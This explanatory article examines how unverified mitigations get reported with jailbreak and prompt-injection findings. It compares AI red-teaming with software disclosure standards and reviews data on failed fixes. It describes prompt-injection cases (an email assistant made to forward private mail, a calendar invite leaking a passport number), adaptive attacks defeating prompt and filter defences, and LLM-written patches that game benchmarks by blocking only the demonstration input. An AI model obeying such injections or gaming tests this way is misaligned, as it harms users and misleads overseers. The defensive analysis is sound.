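# Reporting untested fixes alongside jailbreak and prompt-injection findings

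## What is an unverified mitigation?

An unverified mitigation is a measure that someone recommends against an attack without reporting any test that shows it works. These are common in AI security, where people who find a way around a system's safeguards often publish a suggested fix with the finding. They have usually tried the attack many times, but the fix may be a single sentence that nobody has tested. Because both appear in the same document, readers can easily assume that the measurements cover the fix too. "Unverified" describes only the state of the evidence, so the measure may work very well or do nothing.

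### The attacks and how researchers measure them

Most of the attacks concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what those safeguards are meant to prevent; a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them against its user's interest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as a user working against the developer's intentions and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user's. Usage varies, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues,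 2025) classes a jailbreak as a "direct" prompt injection and calls the hidden kind "indirect".

AI red-teaming is the practice of looking for such attacks so that defenders can learn from them. The name comes from conventional computer security, where a red team simulates an adversary's attacks to help defenders find strategies that work in real operation (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*).

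The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Studies define an attempt differently, so two reports can give very different rates for the same weakness. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), a study of image generators, counts a harmful request as a success if any of up to K tries gets through. If tries were independent, an attack that works on 40% of single tries would score about 92% on a five-try count (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92).

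A defence can be tested with a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of it (a static test), or with attacks redesigned to defeat it by somebody who knows how it works (an adaptive attack). The two methods can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences that only change the text a model receives. One marks off part of that text with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat it, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark, had success rates as low as 1%. When Nasr and colleagues used an automated search to adapt the attacks, the success rate rose above 95% for both defences.

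### Mitigation, workaround and fix

In an invented example, a company sells an email assistant that can read a user's inbox and send messages. A finder (someone who discovers a flaw) emails a test account a hidden instruction to forward private messages to an outside address, then asks the assistant to summarise the inbox. The assistant follows the hidden instruction in 40 of 100 trials. The finder reports this and suggests, without testing the fix, that the company add a line to the system prompt (the instructions the assistant receives before every conversation) telling the assistant to ignore commands found in emails.

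The case is invented but plausible. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind use almost the same scenario to explain how an attack on Google's Gemini models would unfold.

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of an attack, whether or not it removes the cause. For example, if the assistant had to ask the user before sending anything, the hidden instruction might still influence it, but the mail would be sent only if the user agreed. A workaround is a setting or practice that users can adopt to avoid exposure before a fix exists, such as switching off the assistant's permission to send mail. A fix is a change to the product or model meant to stop the attack. It remains a proposed fix until the vendor (whoever maintains the product, here the company) deploys it. The warning line is a proposed fix, and it rates 0 on a scale of evidence that runs from 0 for an untested measure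 to 3 for one that withstands adaptive attack up to a stated effort.

These distinctions matter more in AI than they might elsewhere because many AI flaws may have no full fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix. They cite adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Conventional software flaws can often be fixed with a small code change, so a reader used to those may well expect more from a "recommended mitigation" in an AI report than its author meant.

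Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is an established way for security researchers to make flaws public. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, sometimes through a coordinator, a third party who relays reports between them. The parties keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the vendor works on a fix, and then they publish.

### Three claims in one report

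The finder's write-up on the email assistant makes three separate claims: the attack works, it works because the assistant cannot reliably tell text it should act on from text it should only read, and a warning line in the system prompt would stop it.

The 100 trials are good evidence for the first claim. The measured success rate was 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 50%.

They are weaker evidence for the second. The diagnosis is reasonable, and Shi and colleagues give it for current models in general. To establish it for this assistant, though, the finder would have to vary the supposed cause and check whether the success rate changed, for instance by giving the assistant the same email with and without a clear mark separating it from the user's instructions.

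The trials provide almost no evidence about the third claim, that the warning line makes the attack succeed far less often. All 100 were run without the line, so the success rate with it could be anything from 0 to 100%. The trials give only a rough upper limit on the benefit, since the line cannot lower a 40% success rate by more than about 40 percentage points.

In ordinary software, the first claim often does lead to the third. When a program crashes on a malformed file, the programmer can read the code, see that it never checks the file's length, and add the check. The repair still needs a test, but the inference behind it is short because the source code shows the cause, and the cause more or less determines the repair. Both steps are much harder with a language model. Sinha and colleagues note that it is often difficult to understand why a particular AI failure occurred, because researchers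 know the models mainly by their inputs and outputs. Even a correct diagnosis would not show that the warning line works. If the assistant mixes up instructions and data, the warning is one more instruction for the same model to weigh against the attacker's.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how little we can learn about a defence from attack figures alone. They hid an instruction in a calendar invitation to try to make Gemini 2.0 leak the user's passport number. Their strongest automated attack, a search in which another model writes and refines the hidden text, succeeded in every test case when Gemini had no defence. They then tried eight defences, two of which were written advice to the model. The rates below are for that attack only.

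| Advice added to the prompt | Success of attacks built without the defence | Success of attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of prompt injection, with examples, before the retrieved text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Warning not to reveal private information, after the retrieved text | 1.2% | 10.8% |

Both pieces of advice sound sensible, and both respond to the same attack, which succeeded 100% of the time. A reader could not have told from that rate which advice would work. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the advice's position in the prompt, but the wording also differs, so the comparison does not isolate position. If position is what matters, the invented finder's warning may fail, because it would sit in the system prompt, ahead of the emails. This is only a hint, since the model and the wording are different.

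Shi and colleagues observe that the better defence, a blanket warning, can also get in the way when a user wants the assistant to share private information with somebody trustworthy. A finder who has tested only the attack has no figures on such side effects either.

### What recent attack papers recommend

Untested suggestions can appear wherever people publish attacks. Academic attack papers often close with recommendations for defenders. Independent researchers end their posts with advice to developers, and consultancies commonly set a recommendation beside each finding. Vendors issue advisories on their own products, as Microsoft did in 2025 for a prompt injection that arrived by email (CVE-2025-32711). A vendor may well have tested its advice in-house, but readers can't know that unless the advisory describes the test.

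Three papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how differently authors handle unverified mitigations, but they don't show how common each practice is.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *OTTER*, attack the filters that score incoming prompts for toxic wording. Their method rewords harmful requests so that the score falls. On 457 requests from a standard benchmark, the variant they report model by model raised the average success rate across four GPT models from 7.0% to 75.6%. A section on defence follows, with four sets of recommendations:

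- add classifiers that judge intent, and train them on the attack's own rewrites;
- include mildly worded harmful requests in the safety training of models, and do not count on a stronger model to solve the problem;
- harden the filter first for the categories of harm where the attack does best;
- run the attack automatically whenever a model or filter changes, and retrain the filter on whatever gets through.

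None of the experiments retrains a filter or a model, and none repeats the attack against a hardened one. The claimed protective effect of these measures is therefore unverified. (The third is a matter of priorities, and would need a different sort of test anyway.)

Wang and colleagues ran their rewording method over 100 harmless prompts and found that the toxicity scores hardly changed; the largest increase was 0.0015. They report this as zero false positives on benign prompts, and infer that defenders can add the rewrites to a filter's training data without risk to legitimate queries. The result shows that the method has little effect on harmless prompts, though it is easy to misread as a test of the remedy. Testing the remedy would require retraining a filter and measuring how many harmless prompts it blocks.

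The paper's other two claims also deserve some care. Wang and colleagues count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and one of the two successes they print is a list of motives for espionage. They concede that this count may be too high or too low. As for the cause, they argue that the filter and the model's own refusals depend on the same surface wording, citing a correlation of 0.505 between low toxicity scores and successful attacks. But a rewrite that lowers the score may also change what the prompt asks for, which would produce a similar correlation.

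Mukhopadhyay was more cautious about a rephrasing attack on image generators, which had reported success rates of 83% on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% on the open model Stable Diffusion XL. In the limitations section, Mukhopadhyay states that the work neither proposes nor evaluates concrete countermeasures, that the developers' safety teams were told of the attack before submission, and that there were no confirmed fixes at the time of writing. Mukhopadhyay also suggests that the attack may work because safety training data contain few harmful requests phrased like those in the attack. However, the introduction includes a proposal that developers train models on the paper's attack prompts to improve refusals, which no experiment in the main study tests.

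An attack study can also test mitigations, as Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) did in *LLMail-Inject*. The organisers ran a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. Participants knew which kinds of defence they faced, but not the exact wording of the system prompt. After the first phase, the organisers added a blocklist that caught earlier attacks and paraphrases of them, and put defensive instructions into the system prompt, much like the warning line the invented finder suggests. The second phase drew 90,916 further submissions, so these measures, unlike the recommendations in *OTTER*, were tested against people trying to get past them. However, the organisers used the system-prompt instructions together with all the other defences, so the contest cannot isolate the effect of the instructions and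 does not measure the finder's warning line.

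## How does software security report fixes and workarounds?

In conventional software, the vendor normally confirms the finder's report, tests a fix, and then publishes an advisory to tell users about the flaw. Two international standards describe this process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes remedies, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work between those steps. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a chapter in a guide by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, adapts ISO/IEC 30111 and splits the work into more phases to match what CERT/CC sees in practice.

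### From report to revision

The process starts when a finder reports a flaw. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre includes a model report form for organisations that have no disclosure process yet. The form requires a description of the flaw and steps to reproduce it. The description can include "any mitigations or recommendations", but the form has no question about whether the finder has tried them.

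The vendor then validates the report by following the steps to reproduce, which test only the attack. If the finder from the email-assistant example used this form, the vendor would repeat the hidden instruction, see private mail leave the inbox, and mark the report as "triaged", which means that the vulnerability is real. The vendor would not test the suggested warning line at this step, so a reader who later saw that the report had been validated could easily think the warning line had been tested too.

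The vendor then develops a fix. According to CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation*, the vendor usually finds the flaw in the code, changes the code, tests the change, then packages and distributes it. A report often describes only one way to exploit a flaw when attackers could reach the same code by other routes, so CERT/CC tells developers to look for those routes before concentrating on the reported one. A fix that closes only the reported route would rate 1 on the evidence scale, because it blocks the reported attack but may not stop variants.

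Other people may test the fix as well. CERT/CC's table of roles lists confirming the fix as a task for the reporter. The NCSC says more tentatively that finders "might be able to" retest. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends as a best practice that vendors share fixes and mitigations with the researcher for validation. CISA issued this guidance in July 2026 jointly with other agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. Under NCC Group's *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025), staff at the security consultancy, which often acts as a finder, may help test a vendor's patches or workarounds. As a coordinator, CERT/CC will help a vendor develop and test patches if necessary, according to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.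 CERT/CC's guide for organisations that run the software advises them to test a fix on their own systems before they plan its deployment.

Most of this outside testing is optional, and none of these documents recommends or requires publishing the results. Workarounds get less attention than patches. CERT/CC's table lists developing "advice, workarounds" as a task for vendors and coordinators, but the only check listed at that stage is the reporter confirming the fix. CISA and NCC Group do include mitigations or workarounds in the checks they describe.

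Embargoes also limit the time for testing a fix. CERT/CC prefers a late, well-tested patch to a premature one that creates new problems, and CISA suggests that the parties adjust the embargo to allow for testing. Still, CERT/CC plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, unless it negotiates another date with the reporter. NCC Group generally waits 90 days, but if a fix reaches users within that time, NCC Group publishes 30 days later.

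If the vendor never replies, the finder or coordinator may publish alone. NCC Group's advisories include recommendations for correcting or mitigating the issue, so the public can receive a recommendation that the vendor hasn't tested. NCC Group may also publish early when a design flaw would take major changes to fix properly and a workaround exists. Users then depend on the workaround for longer than usual, so it is more important to know whether it works.

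Release of the fix and publication of the advisory ideally happen together. According to CISA, a good advisory should contain:

- a description of the flaw and its root cause;
- the affected products and versions;
- information for assessing the risk, such as a severity score;
- whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and signs by which users can tell that they have been attacked;
- remediations and, as a separate item, mitigations;
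- the flaw's public identifier, and credit to the researcher.

CISA wants advisories to include both fixes and workarounds, but its list of what to include has no item for the evidence behind them. CERT/CC distinguishes the two by their intended effect. A remediation eliminates the vulnerability, while a mitigation only reduces its impact. CERT/CC treats mitigation advice as a temporary solution at best.

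Errors can enter at this late stage too. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* recommends that the vendor and reporter at least exchange a draft advisory so that each can correct mistakes. It cites Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws made public in January 2018, as a case where coordinators heard too late and, in their hurry, could give wrong or inadequate advice. In its own first note on those flaws, CERT/CC told users to replace their processors, but it soon changed this advice to installing updates.

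After a vendor publishes a fix, users still have to install it, and the vendor may learn that it was inadequate. In the NCSC's model lifecycle, a report moves from "new" to "triaged" to "closed", and one reason for closing it is "remediated", defined as fixed. The lifecycle has no state for a fix that later fails, so the vendor would have to reopen the report or start another.

### What the labels record

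Advisories attach short labels to remedies so that people and software can sort them quickly. The main ones come from four schemes:

- the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format for advisories from the standards body OASIS;
- the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a set of statements about whether a flaw affects a given product;
- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the catalogue that gives each public flaw its identifier;
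- the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

| Label | Does it show that the remedy is official? | Does it show that the remedy works? |
|---|---|---|
| CSAF "vendor fix" | Yes | No, although readers are to assume a full fix unless told otherwise |
| CSAF "mitigation" or "workaround" | No | No |
| VEX "fixed" | Not by itself | No, the issuer asserts it |
| VEX "not affected", because of built-in mitigations | Not by itself | No, the issuer asserts it |
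| CVE "solutions" and "workarounds" | Only if the text mentions it | Only if the text describes a test |
| CVSS 3.1 Remediation Level | Yes | No |
| CVSS 3.1 Report Confidence | No | No, it concerns the flaw |

OASIS's *CSAF v2.0* has five categories of remediation. A "workaround" is a configuration or way of deploying the product that avoids exposure to the flaw. A "mitigation" reduces the risk without resolving the flaw, and need not have the advisory issuer's official approval. A "vendor fix" is an official fix from the product's original author. The other two, "none available" and "no fix planned", are for flaws without a fix.

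A "vendor fix" is assumed by definition to fully resolve the vulnerability unless the advisory notes otherwise. This default is convenient for a company with thousands of machines to patch, but it also means that an official fix is presumed complete even when its published test is poor or there is none.

Each remediation entry must have a category and a free-text description. Optional fields cover the date, a web address and whether the user must restart anything, but there is no field for a test. An issuer can describe a test in the free text, though software that sorts advisories by category won't pick it up. The many "tests" listed in CSAF check the document itself, for instance that its dates are in order and its product names match. The review questions in OASIS's *CSAF Document Checklist* (2022) also check the document. For remediations, the question is whether the advisory describes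 them properly and understandably, in other words whether users can tell what to do.

OASIS's draft *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025) adds the categories "fix planned", for a repair still in development, which version 2.0 put under "none available", and "optional patch", for an update that users may want but don't need for their security. It also adds a product status, "unknown", for a version that may or may not have the flaw and that nobody is investigating. The draft still has no equivalent for a remedy that may or may not work. A note does allow an issuer to recommend a version that still has the flaw if the fixed versions turn out to introduce a more severe one.

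VEX has four statuses: "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". An issuer that uses CSAF to publish VEX statements must include what to do about the flaw in each affected product, even if only to say that no fix will come. For each unaffected product, the issuer must give a reason, and CSAF supplies five standard ones: the component is absent, the vulnerable code is absent, the program never runs that code, an attacker cannot control it, or built-in mitigations already prevent an attacker from using the flaw.

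This last reason deserves more caution than the others. An engineer can confirm that a component is absent by looking, but must run tests to find out whether a mitigation stops an attacker. Yet the issuer can give this reason as a standard code with no evidence attached, and the label then means that users need not do anything. "Under investigation" would not help here, because it means the issuer does not yet know whether a version has the flaw.

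A CVE record has two optional free-text fields for remedies, "solutions" and "workarounds". The organisation that writes the record can describe a test in detail, give a single sentence of advice, or leave both fields empty. The format requires only basics such as a description, the affected products and a reference.

### Remedies in the CVSS score

CVSS 3.1, released in 2019, can account for the availability of a remedy in the severity score. A base score describes the flaw itself. The scorer can then multiply it by three factors that change over time: how developed the available attack code is, the Remediation Level and the Report Confidence. The scorer rounds the result up to one decimal place.

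Remediation Level has a factor of 1 when no remedy exists, 0.97 for a workaround, 0.96 for a temporary fix and 0.95 for an official fix. For a flaw with a base score of 9.8, with the other two factors at 1:

- workaround: 9.8 × 0.97 = 9.506, which rounds up to 9.6;
- official fix: 9.8 × 0.95 = 9.31, which rounds up to 9.4.

When an official fix replaces the workaround, the score drops from 9.6 to 9.4, which is still in the "critical" band (9.0 and above). The score with the workaround is 9.6 regardless of how many attacks the workaround stops.

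These levels depend mainly on who supplied the remedy. In the definitions reproduced in CERT/CC's *Remediation Level*, a "workaround" is an unofficial solution from someone other than the vendor, and an official workaround counts as a "temporary fix". The same setting would score 9.6 if a blogger recommended it and 9.5 if the vendor did (9.8 × 0.96 = 9.408, rounded up). In CSAF it could be a "workaround" in both cases, because the word there refers to the kind of measure.

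Report Confidence measures confidence that the flaw exists and that its technical details are right. It does not cover whether a fix has been tested. Its factor is 1 for a confirmed report, 0.96 for a reasonable one and 0.92 for an unknown one. If the company in the email example reproduced the attack, the report would count as confirmed, whether or not anyone had tested the warning line.

The current version, CVSS 4.0, dropped both metrics. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains the system, published this version in November 2023 and kept only the factor for attack code, now called Exploit Maturity. A CVSS 4.0 score therefore contains no information about fixes. Readers of untested advice have not lost much, because Remediation Level recorded little about whether a fix worked.

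### Log4Shell: a workaround relabelled

Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library that a great many Java programs use. Log4j could treat part of a logged message as a lookup instruction, which let an attacker make it load and run code from a remote server. Attack code became public on 9 December 2021. The flaw had a base score of 10.0, the maximum.

The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, told users to upgrade to version 2.15.0. It also offered temporary workarounds for those who could not upgrade at once. Users on version 2.10 or later could change a setting to turn off lookups in log messages, and users on older versions could delete the component that performed the dangerous kind of lookup.

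On 14 December Apache announced that the fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete in certain non-default configurations, which the setting did not protect either. This second flaw received its own identifier, CVE-2021-45046. Apache first described it as a way to crash a program and gave it a severity score of 3.7, then raised the score to 9.0 within days, after researchers showed that an attacker could sometimes run code. Version 2.16.0, released on 13 December, had already removed message lookups and disabled the underlying feature by default. Two more releases that month addressed separate flaws.

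Apache left the failed setting on its security page but moved it under a heading for older, "discredited" mitigation measures. It explained that these measures only limited exposure, because some parts of the library could still perform lookups with the setting on. Deleting the component was still valid advice for users who could not upgrade.

The labels would not have shown most of this. Version 2.15.0 was a "vendor fix" in CSAF terms, so readers were entitled to assume that it resolved the flaw completely. In CVSS terms it was an "official fix". Both labels correctly identified where the fix came from. On 10 December, the setting and the deletion of the component could both have been labelled "mitigation" or "workaround", and readers could not have told from the label which would last.

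Retesting with only the commonly reported form of the attack would also have missed the problem, because the setting did block that form. To find the gap, a tester had to try other routes to the same code, as CERT/CC recommends. The label "Blocks the reported attack; other routes untested" would have been accurate from the start.

Apache's correction is a good model in other respects. Someone who had applied the setting and returned to the page could find it by name and learn why it was insufficient. If Apache had deleted the advice, that person might have assumed that Apache had nothing more to add about the setting.

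### ProxyNotShell: a workaround revised

Microsoft faced a similar problem in September 2022 with ProxyNotShell, a pair of flaws (CVE-2022-41040 and CVE-2022-41082) in its Exchange email server. Attackers were already using them together to run code on servers, and no patch existed. Microsoft published a rule that made the server reject web requests matching the known attack.

Within days, researchers showed that the pattern was so narrow that a small change to a request would get past it. Microsoft issued an improved rule on 4 October, made more corrections over the following days, and released patches on 8 November.

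In December, the security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers were bypassing the rule by reaching one of the two flaws through a different part of Exchange, where the rule did not apply. Attackers used this route in a ransomware attack on the cloud company Rackspace. An outside adviser to Rackspace told the news site *Dark Reading* that the company had applied Microsoft's mitigation but held off on the patch because of reports that it caused login errors. That was a plausible reason to wait, but Rackspace would have needed to know how much protection the rule gave to weigh it properly.

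Unlike Apache, Microsoft corrected its rule in place and added dated notes about the changes, so the page always showed the latest version. This suits a measure that the vendor can repair, whereas Apache had to withdraw its measure. In both cases, administrators who had followed the first advice by hand needed to learn that it had changed. Microsoft could send new rules automatically to Exchange servers that had its emergency mitigation service switched on, but administrators of other servers had to revisit the page.

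CSAF lets issuers mark an advisory as "interim" when they expect rapid updates, which suggests to readers that they should fetch it more often. It also requires issuers to keep a revision history. But "interim" describes how often the document is likely to change, and a stable document can still contain untested advice.

### What EU law requires

Everything above is voluntary for most vendors. TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* notes that even the joint guidance of July 2026 creates no new legal requirement. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, does create legal requirements for "products with digital elements", which broadly means hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to other devices or networks.

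Article 14 of the Act applies when a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The manufacturer must notify the designated national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in stages:

- within 24 hours, an early warning;
- within 72 hours, general information about the flaw, including any corrective or mitigating measures already taken and any that users can take;
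- within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, a final report with details of the security update or other corrective measures.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, about measures they can apply themselves. The article does not require the manufacturer to state whether anyone has tested those measures.

The Act entered into force in December 2024. These reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most other obligations, including the duty to have a CVD policy, apply from 11 December 2027. CISA's guidance mentions the CVD policy duty in the present tense.

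The 72-hour deadline makes untested advice fairly likely. Suppose the Act had applied in December 2021, and a company whose product contained Log4j had learned of attacks on 10 December. Its notification would have been due by 13 December and could well have listed the setting that Apache found insufficient a day later. The company could have corrected this in its final report, but users who had acted on the first notice would have needed a separate correction.

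## How often do published fixes fail?

The first Log4j and Exchange measures are well known because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often fixes fail in general. For that, researchers need a set of fixes chosen for some other reason and a way to find out which ones failed, and few studies have both. Published failure rates range from about 7% of patches for open-source software to all twelve AI defences in one set. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each study counted and how hard anyone tried to break the fixes.

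### Patches for open-source software

The most useful base rate comes from Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017). They collected 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 publicly catalogued flaws in 682 open-source projects. They could not test thousands of patches, so they searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same flaw or the original patch, as signs that developers had needed to return to the flaw.

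About 22% of the flaws had more than one change. When developers had made all of a flaw's changes within 24 hours, Li and Paxson treated them as one fix. That left 440 flaws, or 14.2% of the total, with changes spread over a longer period. They drew 50 of these at random and read the changes by hand.

In 26 of the 50, the first patch had left the flaw partly open. In 17, it had introduced a new error that needed its own repair (4 flaws had both problems). Scaled up to all the flaws, this gives:

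- incomplete patches: 0.52 × 14.2% ≈ 7%;
- patches that broke something: 0.34 × 14.2% ≈ 5%.

With a sample of only 50, sampling error alone could put the first figure anywhere from about 5.5% to 9%. Li and Paxson also expect both figures to be too low, because their method finds a bad patch only if a developer noticed the problem, repaired it, and mentioned that the repair was connected to the earlier patch.

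A follow-up to an incomplete patch typically took about six months, and users who had installed the first patch had no reason to suspect a problem in the meantime. Woo et al. (2025) warn that developers may assume software is safe when a flaw in it has been only partly fixed.

### Exploited flaws that resemble patched ones

Google's Project Zero tracks zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) found that 6 of the 24 zero-days that defenders caught attackers using that year were closely related to flaws already made public. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 of the 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022 as variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. The full-year count in Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) was 17 of 41, including both ProxyNotShell flaws, which Google lists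 as variants of an earlier attack on Exchange.

These figures (25%, 50% and 41%) are the share of exploited flaws that were variants, not the share of patches that failed. Suppose vendors patch 1,000 flaws in a year, and attackers get around 10 of the patches and also exploit 14 unrelated flaws. Then 10 of the 24 exploited flaws, or 42%, would be variants, although only 1% of the patches had failed.

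"Variant" also covers cases other than failed fixes. One of the 2022 cases is a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, which developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. One of the 2020 cases is a flaw in Apple's font code that resembles one in Microsoft's separate copy of the same code. Google adds that the rise since 2020 may be partly because defenders have become better at recognising variants.

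The Project Zero reports are more informative about how patches fail. Stone calls a patch "correct" if it stops all exploitation of a bug, and "comprehensive" if the vendor has applied it everywhere the bug occurs. Vendors often blocked only the path the reported exploit took, which is level 1 on the evidence scale. A 2019 patch for Google's Chrome browser handled one special case in a calculation, and an attacker could bypass it by changing a couple of lines. The next patch closed that route but introduced another security flaw.

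Some patches did not reach level 1. In 2019, Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer (CVE-2019-1367) that attackers were already using. Stone reports that the demonstration code for the flaw still worked on patched machines, and Microsoft released a second patch that November. Rerunning the original attack would have revealed the problem.

### ToolShell

A more recent case involves SharePoint, Microsoft's server software for sharing documents. According to the security company Rapid7, Viettel Cyber Security combined two SharePoint flaws at the hacking contest Pwn2Own in May 2025 to run code on a server without logging in. The attack became known as ToolShell. Microsoft patched both flaws in its regular update on 8 July.

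Attackers were exploiting SharePoint flaws by 17 July, the earliest date confirmed in Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025). On 19 July, Microsoft acknowledged in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that its July update had only "partially addressed" the flaws under attack. Two new flaws received their own identifiers, and by 21 July Microsoft had published further updates for all supported versions.

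Sophos, Rapid7 and CISA agree that the July patch could be bypassed, but they disagree about which flaws the attackers used. Sophos and Rapid7 report that the attackers exploited CVE-2025-53770, which bypasses the patch. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes a correction of 22 July that names the original pair as the exploited flaws and describes the new ones as "not actively exploited". The same alert notes that CISA had added CVE-2025-53770 to its catalogue of exploited flaws two days earlier. The difference matters because the original attack would work only on servers without the July patch, whereas the bypass would also work on servers that had been patched promptly.

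Microsoft had a working demonstration and about two months, but still released an incomplete fix. In its guidance, it now promises that the later updates "fully protect" customers, but it does not describe a test. It also tells customers to replace their servers' cryptographic keys after updating, which is sensible because an attacker who had already stolen the keys might be able to get back into a patched server.

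### Patches written by language models

Developers increasingly ask language models to write security patches, and researchers usually judge the results with automated tests. Functional tests check that the program still works, and security tests check whether an exploit still succeeds. A patch can pass the available tests and still be wrong, because tests only cover the inputs that somebody thought to include.

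*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes how models can pass a benchmark with patches that the project's maintainer would not want. A model can switch off the affected feature, or make the program recognise and reject the exact input used in the demonstration. It can also exploit the benchmark itself, for example through the project's version history. Developers then train new models on successful attempts, so each false pass teaches a model to write more patches of the same kind.

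The paper argues that a patch which stops the demonstration but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance. I don't think that's true in every case, since blocking a public exploit may delay attacks, but a false pass does make the remaining vulnerability harder to notice.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) measured the gap between passing and being correct on roughly 320 patches for Java programs:

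- 24.8% were fully correct;
- 10.3% passed every functional test but left the program exploitable;
- 51.4% neither fixed the flaw nor preserved the program's functions;
- nearly all the rest did not compile.

Of the patches that kept the program working, about 29% were still insecure (10.3 ÷ 35.1). A company that relied on functional tests would have released them. The problem was worst for flaws in permissions, where 35% of all patches worked but were insecure. For flaws in input validation, 95% of the patches compiled but none fixed the flaw.

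Two other papers report how often attempts to fix flaws succeed, which is slightly different from how often published fixes fail. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) ran both functional and security tests, and the best approach succeeded on 23.0% of its tasks, mostly where a simple change was enough. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier study in which automated repair tools produced a testable patch for about 20% of real flaws. About 44% of these patches fixed the flaw without breaking anything, so the tools fixed roughly 9% of the flaws.

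Newer models will probably improve on these success rates. But passing a functional test will remain weak evidence of a fix however good the model is, because the test doesn't check for the security hole.

### Twelve AI defences under adaptive attack

The most detailed study of AI defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr and colleagues, which appeared in October 2025 and was presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted them to it. Some attacks used automated search or reinforcement learning (in which a model improves its attacks by trial and error), and others came from people. The researchers checked the successes by hand because automated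 scoring can count a failed attack as successful.

Seven of the twelve are additions to an existing AI agent. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are the delimiter and repetition defences described earlier. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters that try to detect malicious text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent still tries to take the same actions. Nasr and colleagues tested all seven on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The table gives the results for two of the four models they used.

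| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Success of ready-made attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Success of adapted attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Success of adapted attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
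| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON stopped the ready-made attack every time, but most adapted attacks succeeded. PIGuard did best against adapted attacks, but it about halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

A static test can also mislead when the model already resists the attack. The ready-made attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. A vendor who added any of the seven defences and reran that attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might well have credited the defence. Similarly, the 1% rate for Spotlighting mentioned earlier appears to come from a model that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the ready-made attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

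Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences which only change the prompt do not make a model more robust. The GPT-5 Mini results do not fit this very well, since adapted attacks succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The difference may be a real benefit or it may be luck, because each figure comes from a single run of the search and results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would succeed against GPT-5 Mini too.

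The remaining five defences did no better:

- RPO, a protective prompt chosen by an optimisation program, let through 98% of adapted jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, let through 100%.
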